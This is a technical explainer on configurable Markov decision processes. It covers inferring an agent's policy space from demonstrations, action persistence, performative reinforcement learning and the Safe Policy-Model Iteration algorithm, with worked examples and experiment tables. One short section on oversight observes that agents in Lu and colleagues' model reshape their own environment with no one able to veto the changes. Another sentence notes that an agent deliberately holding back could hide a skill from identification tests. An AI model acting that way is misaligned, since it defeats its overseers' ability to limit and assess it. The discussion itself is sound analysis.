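A and B conflict only because the same ω applies in both states. If the configurator could use ω = 0 in A and ω = 1 in B, each step would succeed with probability 0.9 and the return from A would be 0.81. If it could set the transition probabilities without constraint, it could make both steps certain to succeed, and the return would be 1. The best return in this problem is therefore 0.09, 0.25, 0.81 or 1, depending on what the configurator can change.

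### Why the agent's abilities matter

Metelli, Manneschi and Restelli (2022) say that a policy space is limited by what the agent can perceive, what it can do, and how it can map observations to actions. In the teaching example, a student may be able to change only one letter's value at a time. In racing, a driver may be unable to feel how much grip the tyres have left.

A minigolf experiment in *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* shows how such a limit changes the best configuration. A simulated player chooses how hard to hit the ball and tries to reach the hole in as few strokes as possible, while a supervisor chooses the length of the putter. Hitting the ball past the hole ends the episode with a large penalty. The best putter length is 5 for a player who knows both the distance to the hole and the friction of the green, but 11.5 for a player who knows only the distance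 and so has to be more cautious. A supervisor who wrongly assumes that the second player knows the friction will choose a putter less than half the best length.

### Working out the policy space from behaviour

The configurator often can't simply ask what the agent can do. The same researchers developed a way to infer it from demonstrations. They begin with a broad family of policies π_θ with d parameters, θ₁ to θ_d, and suppose that the agent can adjust only some of them while the rest stay at zero. For instance, a player who cannot sense friction acts as if the weight on friction were zero. The configurator lets the agent learn its best policy and then records which actions the agent takes in which states.

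For each parameter, the supervisor fits the policy to the recordings twice, once with all parameters free and once with θᵢ held at zero. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two fits:

λᵢ = 2 · [log L(all parameters free) − log L(θᵢ = 0)]

Here L is the probability that the fitted policy assigns to the recorded actions. If λᵢ is large, the recordings are hard to explain without θᵢ, so the agent must be able to control it. The researchers set the threshold for λᵢ using the chi-square distribution, which λᵢ approaches with enough data if θᵢ is really zero, and divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The minigolf policy has six parameters and the permitted error rate is 0.01, so the threshold is about 9.9. At that threshold, the recorded actions are about 140 times as probable with the parameter free as with it held at zero.

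Testing one parameter at a time fails if the same policy can be written in more than one way. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading. Removing either one leaves the fit unchanged, so both would be classed as unused. A second, combinatorial rule tests sets of parameters. It keeps a set if the set explains the recordings and would no longer do so with any member removed. This rule can handle interchangeable parameters, but it requires 2ᵈ tests for d parameters, which is 32 for five and more than a million for twenty.

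The researchers prove that, for a common class of policies, the one-at-a-time rule's errors become exponentially rarer as the number of demonstrations grows. Their bound contains quantities that a supervisor would not know, so they use the chi-square approximation in the experiments.

### Changing the environment to learn about the agent

A parameter may be zero because the agent can't control it or because the agent has no use for it. An agent trying to reach the right-hand edge of a grid ignores its row, even if it can see which row it is in. If the goal moves to the top right corner, the row becomes relevant, and an agent that can see its row will start to use it.

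The supervisor would ideally pick the configuration in which the parameter matters most to the agent's best policy, but finding it directly would require the agent to learn in every candidate. Instead, the supervisor uses the existing recordings to estimate how much a small change in the parameter would affect the return in each candidate configuration. The supervisor then picks the configuration with the largest estimated effect, after subtracting a penalty for configurations that differ greatly from the recorded one, where the estimate is unreliable. The agent learns again in the new configuration, and the supervisor repeats the test.

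They tried this in a five-by-five grid, where the supervisor could change the odds of where the agent and the goal started. In each of 25 runs, the agent could use a random selection of features describing its own row and column and the goal's. The test wrongly attributed abilities to the agent about as often regardless of the amount of data. It missed real abilities less often as data accumulated, and this error rate fell faster when the supervisor also changed the environment.

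In one run, the agent could see everything except the goal's column. At first, most episodes began with the agent at the bottom left and the goal at the bottom right, and the test detected only that the agent could see its own column. The supervisor then spread the starting positions across the grid and eventually identified all the agent's abilities correctly. A version with continuous positions gave similar results.

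In minigolf, the researchers compared four ways of choosing a putter for the player who could not sense friction: picking a length at random between 1 and 15, wrongly assuming that the player could sense friction, identifying the policy space first, and being told the true policy space. Over 100 runs, identifying the policy space worked about as well as being told it, and clearly better than the wrong assumption. When the researchers gave players random sets of features, changing the environment still helped to identify some of the features, but less visibly than in the grid.

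In the third experiment, a simulated car had a speed reading and four distance sensors, but the driver could use only the speed and two of the sensors. The policy was a small neural network, so different parameters could produce the same behaviour. The one-at-a-time rule seemed to do better with few episodes. As the number of episodes grew, the combinatorial rule came close to identifying the right inputs in all 100 runs.

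These results depend on the agent playing its best policy every time. A driver who is still learning, or who deliberately holds back, could appear to lack a skill that would show up later. Repeated testing also requires a lot of retraining. In the grid, the supervisor tried up to three new configurations for each unresolved feature, and the agent relearned in each one over 200 learning steps on batches of 250. This is practical in a simulator, but few racing teams could ask a driver to relearn the car so many times.

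### How often the agent acts

Some choices can be described either as a change to the environment or as a limit on the agent. One is the control frequency, or how often the agent chooses a new action. In *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020) adjust it by repeating each chosen action for k steps, which is called action persistence. With k = 4, a driver sets the steering wheel and holds it for four steps before deciding again.

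One can treat this as a restriction of the policy space to policies that repeat themselves. Equally, one can leave the policies alone and change the environment so that one decision covers k of the original steps. The new transition model gives the state k steps later, the reward becomes

r(s₀,a) + γr(s₁,a) + … + γᵏ⁻¹r(sₖ₋₁,a), averaged over the states that may follow,

and the discount factor becomes γᵏ. The two descriptions give the same returns. The second makes k a configurable parameter, although it changes the reward and discount factor as well as the transition model, whereas the 2018 definition allows only the transition model to change.

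For an agent that learns perfectly, k = 1 is at least as good as any larger value, because an agent that can choose at every step can also choose to repeat itself. The return lost by raising k depends on how quickly the environment changes, since the agent applies old actions to new states. But an agent that learns from limited data can more easily tell which action is better when each lasts longer, because the effects are clearer. In Metelli and colleagues' error bound, the factor that multiplies the estimation errors includes γᵏ/(1−γᵏ). At γ = 0.99, this falls from 99 for k = 1 to about 24 for k = 4.

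Persistent Fitted Q-Iteration estimates the value of each action in each state from a fixed set of recordings made at k = 1. It repeats a cycle of k updates. One update uses the value of the best action in the next state, and the other k − 1 use the value of keeping the current action. The same recordings can therefore serve to evaluate any k.

In a test of balancing a pole on a cart, the average return over 20 runs rose from 169.9 at k = 1 to 239.5 at k = 4, then fell to 10.0 at k = 8. In a simulated moon landing, only k = 4 and k = 8 gave positive average returns. Results were best with k between 1 and 4 on a pendulum task, but with k = 8 or more for a simulated two-legged walker, so no value of k suits every task.

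To choose k without further trials, the researchers take the algorithm's predicted return and subtract a penalty for inconsistency in its value estimates. This rule picked k = 4 for the pole in every run. In the other tasks it sometimes missed the best k, usually with little loss in performance.

They also varied the amount of data in a trading simulator based on real market prices. With 10, 30 or 50 recorded trajectories, repeating each action for 2, 4 or 8 steps earned more than choosing an action at every step (k = 1). With larger batches, including the 400 trajectories that Metelli singles out, k = 1 was best. A trader who decides less often because there is little data should therefore reconsider as more data becomes available.

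## Deciding who chooses the configuration

Either the agent or someone else can choose among the possible configurations. In Metelli's examples, a racing driver can turn a dial on the car's console, a track engineer can set the same dial before the race, and a teacher can adapt to a student. In another example, a supermarket owner arranges the shelves to sell more, while the customers want to find a few things and leave.

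| Who chooses | What they must know | When they act | Who can reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent (a driver at the console) | What each setting does | Before an episode | The agent, before the next episode |
| A supervisor with the same goal (a track engineer, a teaching platform) | What each setting does, and what the agent can perceive and do | Before an episode | The supervisor; the agent can only adapt |
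| An outside party with its own goal (a supermarket owner) | Its own reward, and how the agent responds to each setting | Before the agent, which then responds | The outside party; the agent can only adapt |

An engineer or a teaching platform has to infer the agent's abilities, for instance with the tests described in the previous section. The supermarket owner has a harder task. *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the owner knows the shop's profits but not what the customers want. The owner therefore has to rearrange the shelves and watch what people do, whereas an owner who knew what the customers wanted could calculate their response to every arrangement and choose the best without trying any.

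The timing of the choice can matter as much as knowledge. In the 2018 definition, the configurator chooses before seeing where the episode starts. In the earlier example, the agent has to get from A to B and then to C. Suppose one episode in five starts at B. The best setting chosen in advance gives an average return of about 0.31. An agent that sees the starting state first can use one setting for A and another for B, and averages 0.38 with the same dial.

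The right to reverse a choice may also be of little use in practice. Metelli notes that configuration happens less often than policy updates and may be expensive, so an engineer may have to keep a bad configuration for some time.

### Giving the agent configuration actions

Metelli and colleagues considered adding the settings to the agent's list of actions and rejected the idea. If a supervisor holds the controls, they argued, it is inappropriate to make them part of the agent. If the agent holds the controls, it would no longer be learning a policy in the usual sense. It would be learning a state kernel, the probability of moving from one state to another with the actions averaged out:

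P^π(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

Different pairs of policy and configuration can produce the same kernel. Suppose a driver approaching a bend can brake early or late. In one car, early braking keeps the car on the track 90 per cent of the time and late braking 50 per cent, so a driver who does each equally often stays on 70 per cent of the time. In a second car, early braking also succeeds 90 per cent of the time but late braking succeeds 60 per cent, so a driver who brakes early on a third of approaches stays on 70 per cent of the time too. Anyone who sees only the 70 per cent can't tell which car it was, or whether the rules allowed it. Metelli and colleagues concluded that merging the two decisions hides which effects come from the policy. It also makes it difficult to restrict the configurations precisely or to recover the best policy and configuration afterwards.

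Even if a team keeps the decisions separate, it cannot always tell which one produced a gain. In the table of drivers and cars, going from a cautious driver in a low-speed car to an aggressive driver in a high-speed car raises the return from 6 to 9. If the driving changes first, the return falls by 3, then rises by 6 when the car changes. If the car changes first, the return falls by 2, then rises by 5 when the driving changes. Neither change raises the return on its own, so the gain of 3 comes from the combination. The team can discover this because separate decisions let it measure all four pairings.

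The difficulty of imposing limits depends on when the agent can configure the environment. If it can do so at every step, it may choose a different setting in every state, as in Srivastava's relay example. Alternatively, the agent can pick a permitted setting in a single opening move, and that setting can be recorded as part of the state for the rest of the episode. This is an ordinary MDP in which the limits are the list of opening moves and the chosen configuration can be read from the state, but ten settings mean ten times as many states. Metelli's dissertation also includes a reduction of the cooperative Conf-MDP to an MDP. The 2018 argument is therefore strong against configuration actions throughout an episode but much weaker against a single one at the start.

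### Treating the supervisor as a second player

Metelli and colleagues also rejected a cooperative multi-agent model, in which several agents act in one environment towards a shared goal. Without a supervisor, there is only one learner. If there is a supervisor, it selects the environment from outside and does not act in it, and the agent may not know that the supervisor exists.

This is a good reason not to model the engineer as a second driver, but game theory also covers players who make a single, unseen move before the others act. The Milan group used a game of this kind when they studied configurators with their own goals. Ramponi and colleagues described their results as multi-agent reinforcement learning.

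The order of moves matters in the cooperative case. If the engineer and the driver choose simultaneously, they can get stuck at a return of 6, like the team that improved one side at a time. If the engineer goes first and correctly anticipates the driver's response, she chooses the high-speed car and they get a return of 9. A multi-agent model that gives the two the same role is therefore misleading here.

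### Agents that change their own environment

Lu and colleagues nevertheless let the agent choose the configuration, through what they call model-changing actions. In their most general version, the agent can change the transition model at certain steps, and each change lasts until the next one. They acknowledge that most MDP theory does not apply to this version, so they solve two narrower ones.

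The first is the two-level model of the robot and the stepping stones, where the robot's transition model P is the state of the upper level. A model-changing action b turns P into P' with probability Q(P'|P,b). The long-run value of having P is

W(P) = max over b of { Σ Q(P'|P,b) [ J\*(P') + λW(P') ] − C(P,b) }

where the sum runs over P', J\*(P') is the return of the best policy under P', C is the cost of the change and λ is the upper level's discount factor. The algorithm applies value iteration twice, meaning that it recalculates every value from the others until they stop changing. It first finds J\* for each available transition model and then finds W. (The update as printed omits C, which their definition of the reward includes, so anyone implementing it should put the cost back.)

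To see what the upper level adds, suppose the team has a low-speed car and can attempt a refit that produces a high-speed one with probability 0.8. The best return is 6 with the low-speed car and 9 with the high-speed one, so attempting the refit raises the expected return of the next race by 2.4. A configurator who looked only one race ahead would therefore reject any attempt that cost more than 2.4. But a successful refit lasts, so at λ = 0.9 the attempt is worth making at any cost up to 24.

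One can also add levels. Lu and colleagues describe legislation that shapes a central bank's options, and those options in turn shape the economy where people produce and consume.

The guarantees bound the effect of estimation errors. The agent estimates each transition model by counting what followed each action. If no estimated event probability is off by more than δ, the value of a policy is off by at most γδV_max/(1−γ), where V_max is the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 90δ, so a probability error of 0.01 could shift a return by up to 0.9 out of 10. At the upper level, imprecise changes add to the error, and the bound is also divided by 1−λ. With γ and λ both at 0.95, as in one experiment, the two divisions multiply errors by 400.

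The upper-level bound is also too small as printed, because it multiplies the error by the largest starting probability. If every state's value is off by 1, the average over starting states is off by 1 too, however many states there are. Replacing that factor with 1 corrects the bound.

The second version is the one with the deteriorating road, in which the agent adds a correction x to each episode's transition model within a total budget. For a fixed policy and a small correction, Lu and colleagues approximate the new values by

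V(P + x) ≈ N + MxN, with N = (I − γP)⁻¹r and M = γ(I − γP)⁻¹

Here P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, I is the identity matrix, r lists the rewards and N lists the present values. The approximation makes the objective linear in x, so standard convex optimisation can find the best correction. It is inaccurate for large changes. For example, a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and continues with probability 0.5 has a value of 1.82 at γ = 0.9. Raising the probability to 0.8 increases the value to 3.57, but the approximation gives 2.71, which captures only about half the true gain. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation in small steps. Their simplified problem also drops the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which a user would have to restore.

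They tested this version on an invented problem with three states and two episodes. The best corrections raised the average state value by 84 per cent compared with no configuration, while random corrections lowered it at some budgets.

Lu and colleagues tested the two-level model on a toy market, where an agent buys and sells an asset under boom, recession or stable conditions. The model-changing actions lower, raise or keep the interest rate. Over 100 test episodes, the computed rate policy earned more than random rate changes or conditions drawn at random, and came closest to the return under permanently ideal conditions. They also reported improved returns from switching between four versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole, with different masses and pole lengths. In a grid world, they trained a neural network to adjust the probability that the agent slips. All these environments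 were small and simulated, so the results show that the method can work but give little evidence of how it would perform on a real river or economy.

The two-level model largely avoids the 2018 objection, because the configuration changes only between episodes and the algorithm calculates the best return for each transition model separately. The two decisions remain distinct, even though one agent makes both. The objection still applies to the general version, for which Lu and colleagues offer no algorithm.

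### What this means for oversight

Lu and colleagues do not discuss oversight. Their agent configures the environment to increase its own reward, limited only by costs, budgets and the list of available changes. Nobody else in the model can veto or undo a change. In the toy market, read literally, the trader also sets the interest rate. The general framework even lets an agent change its rewards and which actions it will have later, although the algorithms change neither.

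A supervisor could forbid some changes, but this is a weak safeguard when the results are random. In the toy market, every interest-rate decision has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to a recession, depending on the decision and current conditions. Forbidding particular decisions would lower the risk without ruling out a recession.

In the most relevant argument in this literature, Metelli and colleagues (2018) say that merging configuring with acting makes the two difficult to distinguish. A supervisor who wants to limit what an agent does to its environment has to be able to distinguish them. The paper is about how to set up an optimisation problem, and it offers no evidence about how agents that can configure their environment behave.

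### When the agent does not know about the configurator

An agent that doesn't know about the configurator sees the dynamics drift for no apparent reason, as they would on a drying track. Metelli assumes that the agent adopts its best response to each change, the optimal policy for the new configuration, so the configurator can plan around it. An agent that knows about the configurator may behave more strategically, which calls for a different game-theoretic solution.

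In practice, an unaware agent may be slow to find the best response because its old experience misleads it. Suppose a driver has tried each style 50 times in the low-speed car, averaging 6 when cautious and 3 when aggressive. The team then switches to the high-speed settings without telling the driver. If the driver keeps trying both styles equally and averages all the results, aggressive driving looks better only after more than 30 further tries of each. A driver who knew about the switch could discard the old results and notice the difference almost immediately.

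The delay can also mislead the configurator. Just after the switch, a driver who is still cautious earns only 4, so a team that judged the new settings at that point would change them back. The team should either tell the driver or wait.

Ramponi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent plays a best response from the first episode. One of their algorithms records only the first action it observes in each state at each time step. If the agent were still adapting and later changed its action, the algorithm would not update the record.

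### Environments that react to the policy

An agent's behaviour can also change the dynamics without anyone choosing the change. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a recommender system, which alters who uses it and how they behave. Pedestrians and other drivers may also behave differently around self-driving cars. Mandal and colleagues assign each policy π its own transition model P_π and reward function r_π, and deliberately do not attribute the reaction to anyone's goals. Choosing a policy therefore also determines the environment, whereas a Conf-MDP allows any permitted policy to be paired with any permitted configuration.

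Suppose that cautious driving always led to the high-speed car and aggressive driving to the low-speed one. Only two of the four returns in the table would then be possible, 4 for cautious driving and 3 for aggressive driving, so the driver should be cautious. But a driver who assumed the car would stay high-speed would switch to aggressive driving, expecting 9, and get 3. In the low-speed car, the driver would switch back, expecting 6, and get 4, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

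Mandal and colleagues call a policy performatively optimal if it earns the most reward once the environment has reacted to it, and performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces. In this example, cautious driving is optimal, and neither driving style is stable.

They show that a stable policy and an optimal one can differ even when both exist. Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent chooses a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy chooses a a quarter of the time and averages 0.525. This policy is not stable because the reward is then 0.55 for b and only 0.45 for a, which gives the agent a reason to choose b every time. Once it does, the reward for b falls to 0.5.

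The usual method is repeated retraining, which means deploying a policy, letting the environment react, finding the best policy for the changed environment and deploying that. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges to a stable policy if the environment reacts smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. Their condition is extremely conservative. With ten states, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and a sensitivity of only 0.001 in the transitions, the penalty's weight would have to exceed about 190,000, so the penalty would far outweigh rewards of at most 1.

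Some environments take time to react. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the current dynamics depend on the previous ones as well as on the policy, and combines data from several deployments when retraining. An agent that sees drift could hold its policy constant for a while to help identify the cause. If the environment is only reacting to the policy, the dynamics should settle, whereas a drying track will keep changing.

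Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. Their algorithm makes small changes to the policy in opposite directions, measures each version in the environment it produces, and moves towards the better results. It was the first to reach the optimum in polynomial time, but it needs an environment that reacts smoothly to policy changes, frequent visits to every state, and a penalty strong enough to outweigh the environment's shifts. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is now the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. In a simulation, the algorithm did better than repeated retraining.

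*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption of smooth reactions and lets the agent draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. The agent can then always approach local stability, where no change of actions would help, judged by the states its present policies visit. Global stability also counts the states that a different policy would reach. Mandal constructs an example in which local stability is perfect but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. Limiting how far the transition model can move reduces the shortfall, but an agent that learns only from its own trajectories cannot always eliminate it.

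## Optimising both when the dynamics are known

If the team knows which transition model each configuration produces, it can calculate a good policy and configuration together before anyone touches the car. Metelli and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this case, Safe Policy-Model Iteration (SPMI), in the paper that defined the Conf-MDP. SPMI starts from any policy and configuration and improves them in many small steps, each guaranteed not to lower the return. It requires finitely many states and actions, a shared reward function, and a known transition model for every configuration. The steps are calculations, so the team can run 16,000 of them on a computer without driving any laps.

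SPMI extends older methods that changed only the policy. In 2002, Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration moved a policy only part of the way towards one that appeared better, so that the return could not fall. Pirotta and colleagues refined the step size in 2013 and called their version safe policy iteration (SPI). In SPMI, the Milan group also applied the same reasoning to the transition model.

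### Valuing a next state

For a given pair of policy and configuration, V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. Both are standard in reinforcement learning. To compare transition models, Metelli and colleagues add a third quantity, the expected return once the next state s' is also known:

U(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + γV(s')

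The policy advantage Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The model advantage U(s,a,s') − Q(s,a) measures how much better a next state is than the environment's average outcome for that state and action.

The earlier agent, which must get from A to B and then to C, where it earns 1, now has γ = 0.9. At ω = 0, the first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so the expected return from A is 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.073. The expected return from B is 0.09. At B, reaching C is worth 0.9 and failing is worth 0, so subtracting 0.09 from each gives model advantages of 0.81 for C and −0.09 for failure.

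SPMI scores a different transition model by averaging these advantages using the new model's probabilities. The model at ω = 1 reaches C from B with probability 0.9, so its advantage at B is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.72. Its advantage at A is −0.065 because it makes success less likely there. SPMI then weights each state by the discounted share of time the agent currently spends in it, which is 0.1 for A and 0.081 for B. This gives an expected model advantage, written 𝔸_P below, of about 0.052. The expected policy advantage 𝔸_π comes from the same calculation with a new policy in place of a new model.

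### Why the advantage is not enough

Dividing an expected advantage by 1 − γ gives the rate at which the return starts to rise as the model moves towards the new one. In the example, a full switch from ω = 0 to ω = 1 leaves the return at 0.073, because it only exchanges the easy step and the hard one. Extrapolating from the initial rate of 0.52 would predict a rise from 0.07 to 0.59. That prediction is wrong because it assumes the agent still reaches B in 90 per cent of episodes, when after the switch it reaches B in only 10 per cent.

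Using the new visiting times in place of the old ones would make the calculation exact, but those times depend on the new policy and model in a complicated way. Metelli and colleagues therefore keep the old times and subtract a penalty large enough to cover the worst error this can cause:

J(P',π') − J(P,π) ≥ (𝔸_P + 𝔸_π)/(1−γ) − γ·ΔQ·D / (2(1−γ)²)

ΔQ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of Q, and D measures how far the policy and model have moved. The distance between two probability distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the policy, let e_π be the average distance over the states the agent currently visits and m_π the largest distance in any state. With e_P and m_P defined in the same way for the model,

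D = e_π(m_π + m_P) + e_P(m_π + γm_P).

The penalty is a product because harm requires both a shift in the visiting times and a difference in gains between states. If the gains were equal, the shift would do no harm. The shift is at most γ/(1−γ) times e_π + e_P, and the largest distances limit how much the gains can differ. Both limits shrink in proportion to the move, so halving a move halves the advantage but quarters the penalty. A small enough move towards a target with a positive advantage therefore always helps.

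The derivation also contains a tighter bound that treats policy and model as one state kernel. SPMI doesn't use it, because the kernel can only be changed through the policy, which the agent controls, and the model, which the configurator controls. The looser bound that SPMI uses keeps the contributions of policy and model separate, which is why it is called decoupled.

### Choosing the size of a step

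At each iteration SPMI chooses a target policy π̄ and a target model P̄ and moves part of the way towards them:

π' = απ̄ + (1−α)π

P' = βP̄ + (1−β)P

Here α and β lie between 0 and 1. SPMI chooses the values for which the bound is highest.

Suppose only the model moves, with γ = 0.9, an expected model advantage of 0.02 for the full target, a value range ΔQ of 1, and distances of 0.5 (largest) and 0.2 (average). The bound becomes

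0.02β/0.1 − 0.9² × 0.5 × 0.2 × β²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.2β − 4.05β².

It is highest at β = 0.025, where the guaranteed gain is about 0.0025. Any β above about 0.05 has no guarantee at all. In general, the best model-only step is

β₀ = (1−γ)𝔸_P / (γ²·ΔQ·m_P·e_P).

Anyone implementing SPMI should compute the gain by substituting β₀ into the bound, as above. The formula for the gain in the 2018 paper's appendix has a stray factor of 1 − γ, which would reduce the gain from 0.0025 to 0.00025. Metelli's dissertation gives the formula without that factor but defines distances to be half as large, so formulas from the two texts should not be mixed.

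The formula for the best policy-only step, α₀, is the same except that it uses the policy's quantities and has γ instead of γ². A model step therefore has a slightly larger guaranteed improvement than a policy step with the same advantage and distances, because changing the transition model affects only the rewards from the next state on.

SPMI also considers moving one side all the way to its target and the other by the best amount given that move:

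α₁ = α₀ − ½(e_P/e_π + m_P/m_π)

β₁ = β₀ − (1/2γ)(e_π/e_P + m_π/m_P)

It replaces negative values by 0 and values above 1 by 1. If we add to the example a target policy with an advantage of 0.03 and the same distances as the model, the four candidates are:

| Candidate | α | β | Guaranteed change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.033 | 0 | +0.0050 |
| Model only | 0 | 0.025 | +0.0025 |
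| Model all the way, policy by α₁ | 0 | 1 | −3.85 |
| Policy all the way, model by β₁ | 1 | 0 | −4.20 |

SPMI would change only the policy in this iteration. Taking the two small steps together would guarantee a gain of only 0.00006, because D contains products of the policy's distances and the model's. Metelli and colleagues prove that the best pair (α, β) always has at least one value equal to 0 or 1, so these four candidates are enough. Although SPMI optimises the policy and the model jointly, it therefore spends much of its time changing just one of them, and it chooses which one at every iteration.

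### Choosing a target

If the configurator can choose every transition freely, the obvious target is the greedy model, which sends each state-action pair to the next state with the highest U. If it can only mix vertex models, the greedy choice is the vertex with the largest expected advantage. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state.

Greedy targets can change between iterations, and the steps towards them then partly cancel out. By default, SPMI uses a persistent choice, which calculates the bound for both the new greedy target and the previous target and keeps the one with the higher guarantee. On the smallest teaching problem, the greedy version changed its target policy far more often and converged more slowly.

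A complete iteration then looks like this:

1. Calculate V, Q, U and the visiting times for the current pair.
2. Choose a target policy and a target model.
3. Calculate their expected advantages and their distances from the current pair.
4. Evaluate the bound at the four candidates and take the best step.

SPMI repeats this until both expected advantages fall below a threshold ε, so it can stop before finding the best pair, like the team in the table of drivers and cars.

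### Why a run takes thousands of iterations

A guaranteed gain of 0.0025 is small, and later guaranteed gains are often smaller because they depend on the square of the advantage. For given distances, a target with half the advantage guarantees a quarter of the gain.

A higher discount factor and a wider range of values also shrink the steps. The teaching experiments used γ = 0.99 and a value range of 9.56. Substituting these figures into the example reduces both β and the guaranteed gain to about 0.0002. Metelli plots the guaranteed gain for the smallest teaching problem on a scale marked in ten-thousandths.

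The return can rise by more than the guaranteed gain. In the A-to-C example, the first step from ω = 0 has β = 0.014 and a guaranteed gain of 0.0036, but the return rises by 0.0071. Even so, SPMI takes about 65 steps to get within 1 per cent of the best return, although the problem has only one parameter to adjust. The best setting is halfway between the two vertices, so the steps get shorter as SPMI approaches it.

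If the best setting is a vertex, SPMI can keep that vertex as its target. As the remaining distance shrinks, the advantage falls roughly in proportion to the distance, but the penalty falls with the square of the distance. The fraction β therefore grows until it reaches 1, and the last step lands exactly on the target. In the smallest teaching problem, α and β grew roughly exponentially and every method finished in a finite number of steps.

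The experiments also set ε to 0, so the published counts are for runs that continued until no improvement remained. An engineer willing to accept a return slightly below the best could stop earlier.

### The student and the teacher

In the first experiment, which uses the earlier teaching program, the student tries to satisfy equations by assigning numbers to letters. Metelli and colleagues describe each problem by four numbers: the number of letters, the highest value a letter can take, the total amount by which the student can change the values in one turn, and the most letters an equation can contain. In problem 2-1-1-2, two letters can each be 0 or 1, and the student can change only one of them per turn. A state consists of an assignment and an equation, so this problem has 12 states, while the larger ones have 45, 72 or 112. Episodes last ten turns, and the student and the program both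 begin by choosing at random.

Problem 2-1-1-2 is small enough to work out the best returns by hand. If the starting state is random, they are:

| | Random teacher | Best teacher for that student |
|---|---|---|
| Random student | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Student who learns the best policy | 8.0 | 9.4 |

The lower right entry is the joint optimum. With a random teacher, even the best student fails about one equation in six, for example when both letters are 0 and the equation is A + B = 2. A configured teacher avoids such equations after the first turn. These figures agree with the experiment's main result, that learning the policy and the model together led to a higher return than learning either alone.

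The Milan group compared SPMI with four other ways of ordering the same kind of update. SPMI-sup uses a looser bound, based only on the largest distances. A second variant has to alternate between policy and model. The other two finish one side completely before starting the other. The table gives the number of iterations to convergence, with a limit of 50,000:

| Problem | SPMI | SPMI-sup | Alternating | Policy first | Model first |
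|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1-1-2 | 16,234 | 18,054 | 30,923 | 22,130 | 7,705 |
| 2-1-2-2 | 2,839 | 3,194 | 5,678 | 2,839 | 12,973 |
| 2-2-1-2 | 20,345 | 18,287 | over 50,000 | 39,722 | 10,904 |
| 2-2-2-2 | 12,025 | 14,315 | over 50,000 | over 50,000 | 15,257 |
| 2-3-1-2 | 14,187 | 13,391 | 11,772 | over 50,000 | 12,183 |
| 3-1-1-2 | 15,410 | 17,929 | 22,707 | 31,122 | 14,257 |
| 3-1-2-2 | 3,313 | 3,313 | 8,434 | 3,313 | 22,846 |
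| 3-1-3-2 | 2,945 | 3,435 | 5,891 | 2,945 | 18,090 |

Both the paper and the dissertation give the last two columns the same policy-first heading. The last column must be model first, because the dissertation's text describes model first as faster than SPMI on 2-1-1-2 and policy first as slower.

SPMI was the sole fastest method on one of the eight problems, 2-2-2-2, and tied for fastest on three others, 2-1-2-2, 3-1-2-2 and 3-1-3-2. The ties arose because the student in those three problems can change enough letters in one turn to satisfy any equation, so the best student earns the full reward with any teacher and configuration gains nothing. SPMI took exactly as many iterations as the policy-first order, which suggests that it updated only the policy. Alternating took about twice as many on two of these problems, as one would expect if every second update was wasted. Model first was by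 far the slowest because it began by optimising the model, which could not raise the best achievable reward.

Model first converged sooner than SPMI on four of the five problems where the teacher matters. Metelli attributes the result on 2-1-1-2 to the local information that SPMI uses. At the start, improving the student raises the return faster, as the hand-worked table also suggests, so SPMI brings the student close to its best before it adjusts the teacher. Model first has a lower return early on but converges in less than half as many iterations. It is the better choice on this problem if all that matters is how soon the calculation ends. SPMI is better if the return along the way matters, for instance because the team may have to stop early.

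SPMI's main advantage in this experiment is that the user doesn't need to know in advance which order suits the problem. Every fixed order did badly on some problems. Alternating and policy first each reached the iteration limit twice, and model first took more than four times as long as SPMI on all three problems where configuration was useless. Across all eight problems, SPMI took about 87,000 iterations and model first about 114,000. The tighter bound contributed less to this result, since SPMI-sup, which does without it, took about 92,000 iterations in total and was faster than SPMI on two problems.

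### The racetrack

The second experiment used the simplified car whose stability and engine boost can be adjusted. The driver had five actions and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the finish within 20 steps, with γ = 0.9. Only stability could change on tracks T1, T3 and T4 and in one version of T2. Each of these cases had two vertex models and either 450 or 675 states. A second version of T2 also allowed engine boost to change, and had four vertex models and 451 states.

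On T1, SPMI had a higher return during learning than SPMI-sup, alternating updates, the greedy version and the model-first order. Configuring the car first helped little while the driver was still choosing actions almost at random. The policy-first order came close to SPMI, so deciding what to update at each iteration had only a small benefit here.

The two methods reached similar results by different routes. The best car for T1 mixes the two stability settings. SPMI first moved to maximum high-speed stability, which helped it improve the driving policy early on, and later moved back towards the mixture. The policy-first order left the car unchanged until it had finished optimising the driving policy, then went straight to the best mixture. Metelli and colleagues value SPMI's indirect route because the return kept rising throughout. On a real car, however, this route would mean refitting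 the car in one direction and then partly undoing the work, and the bound does not include the cost of refitting.

SPMI also had better learning curves on T3 and T4, where it converged much faster than on T1. The best configuration on those tracks was a single vertex, which SPMI could keep as a fixed target.

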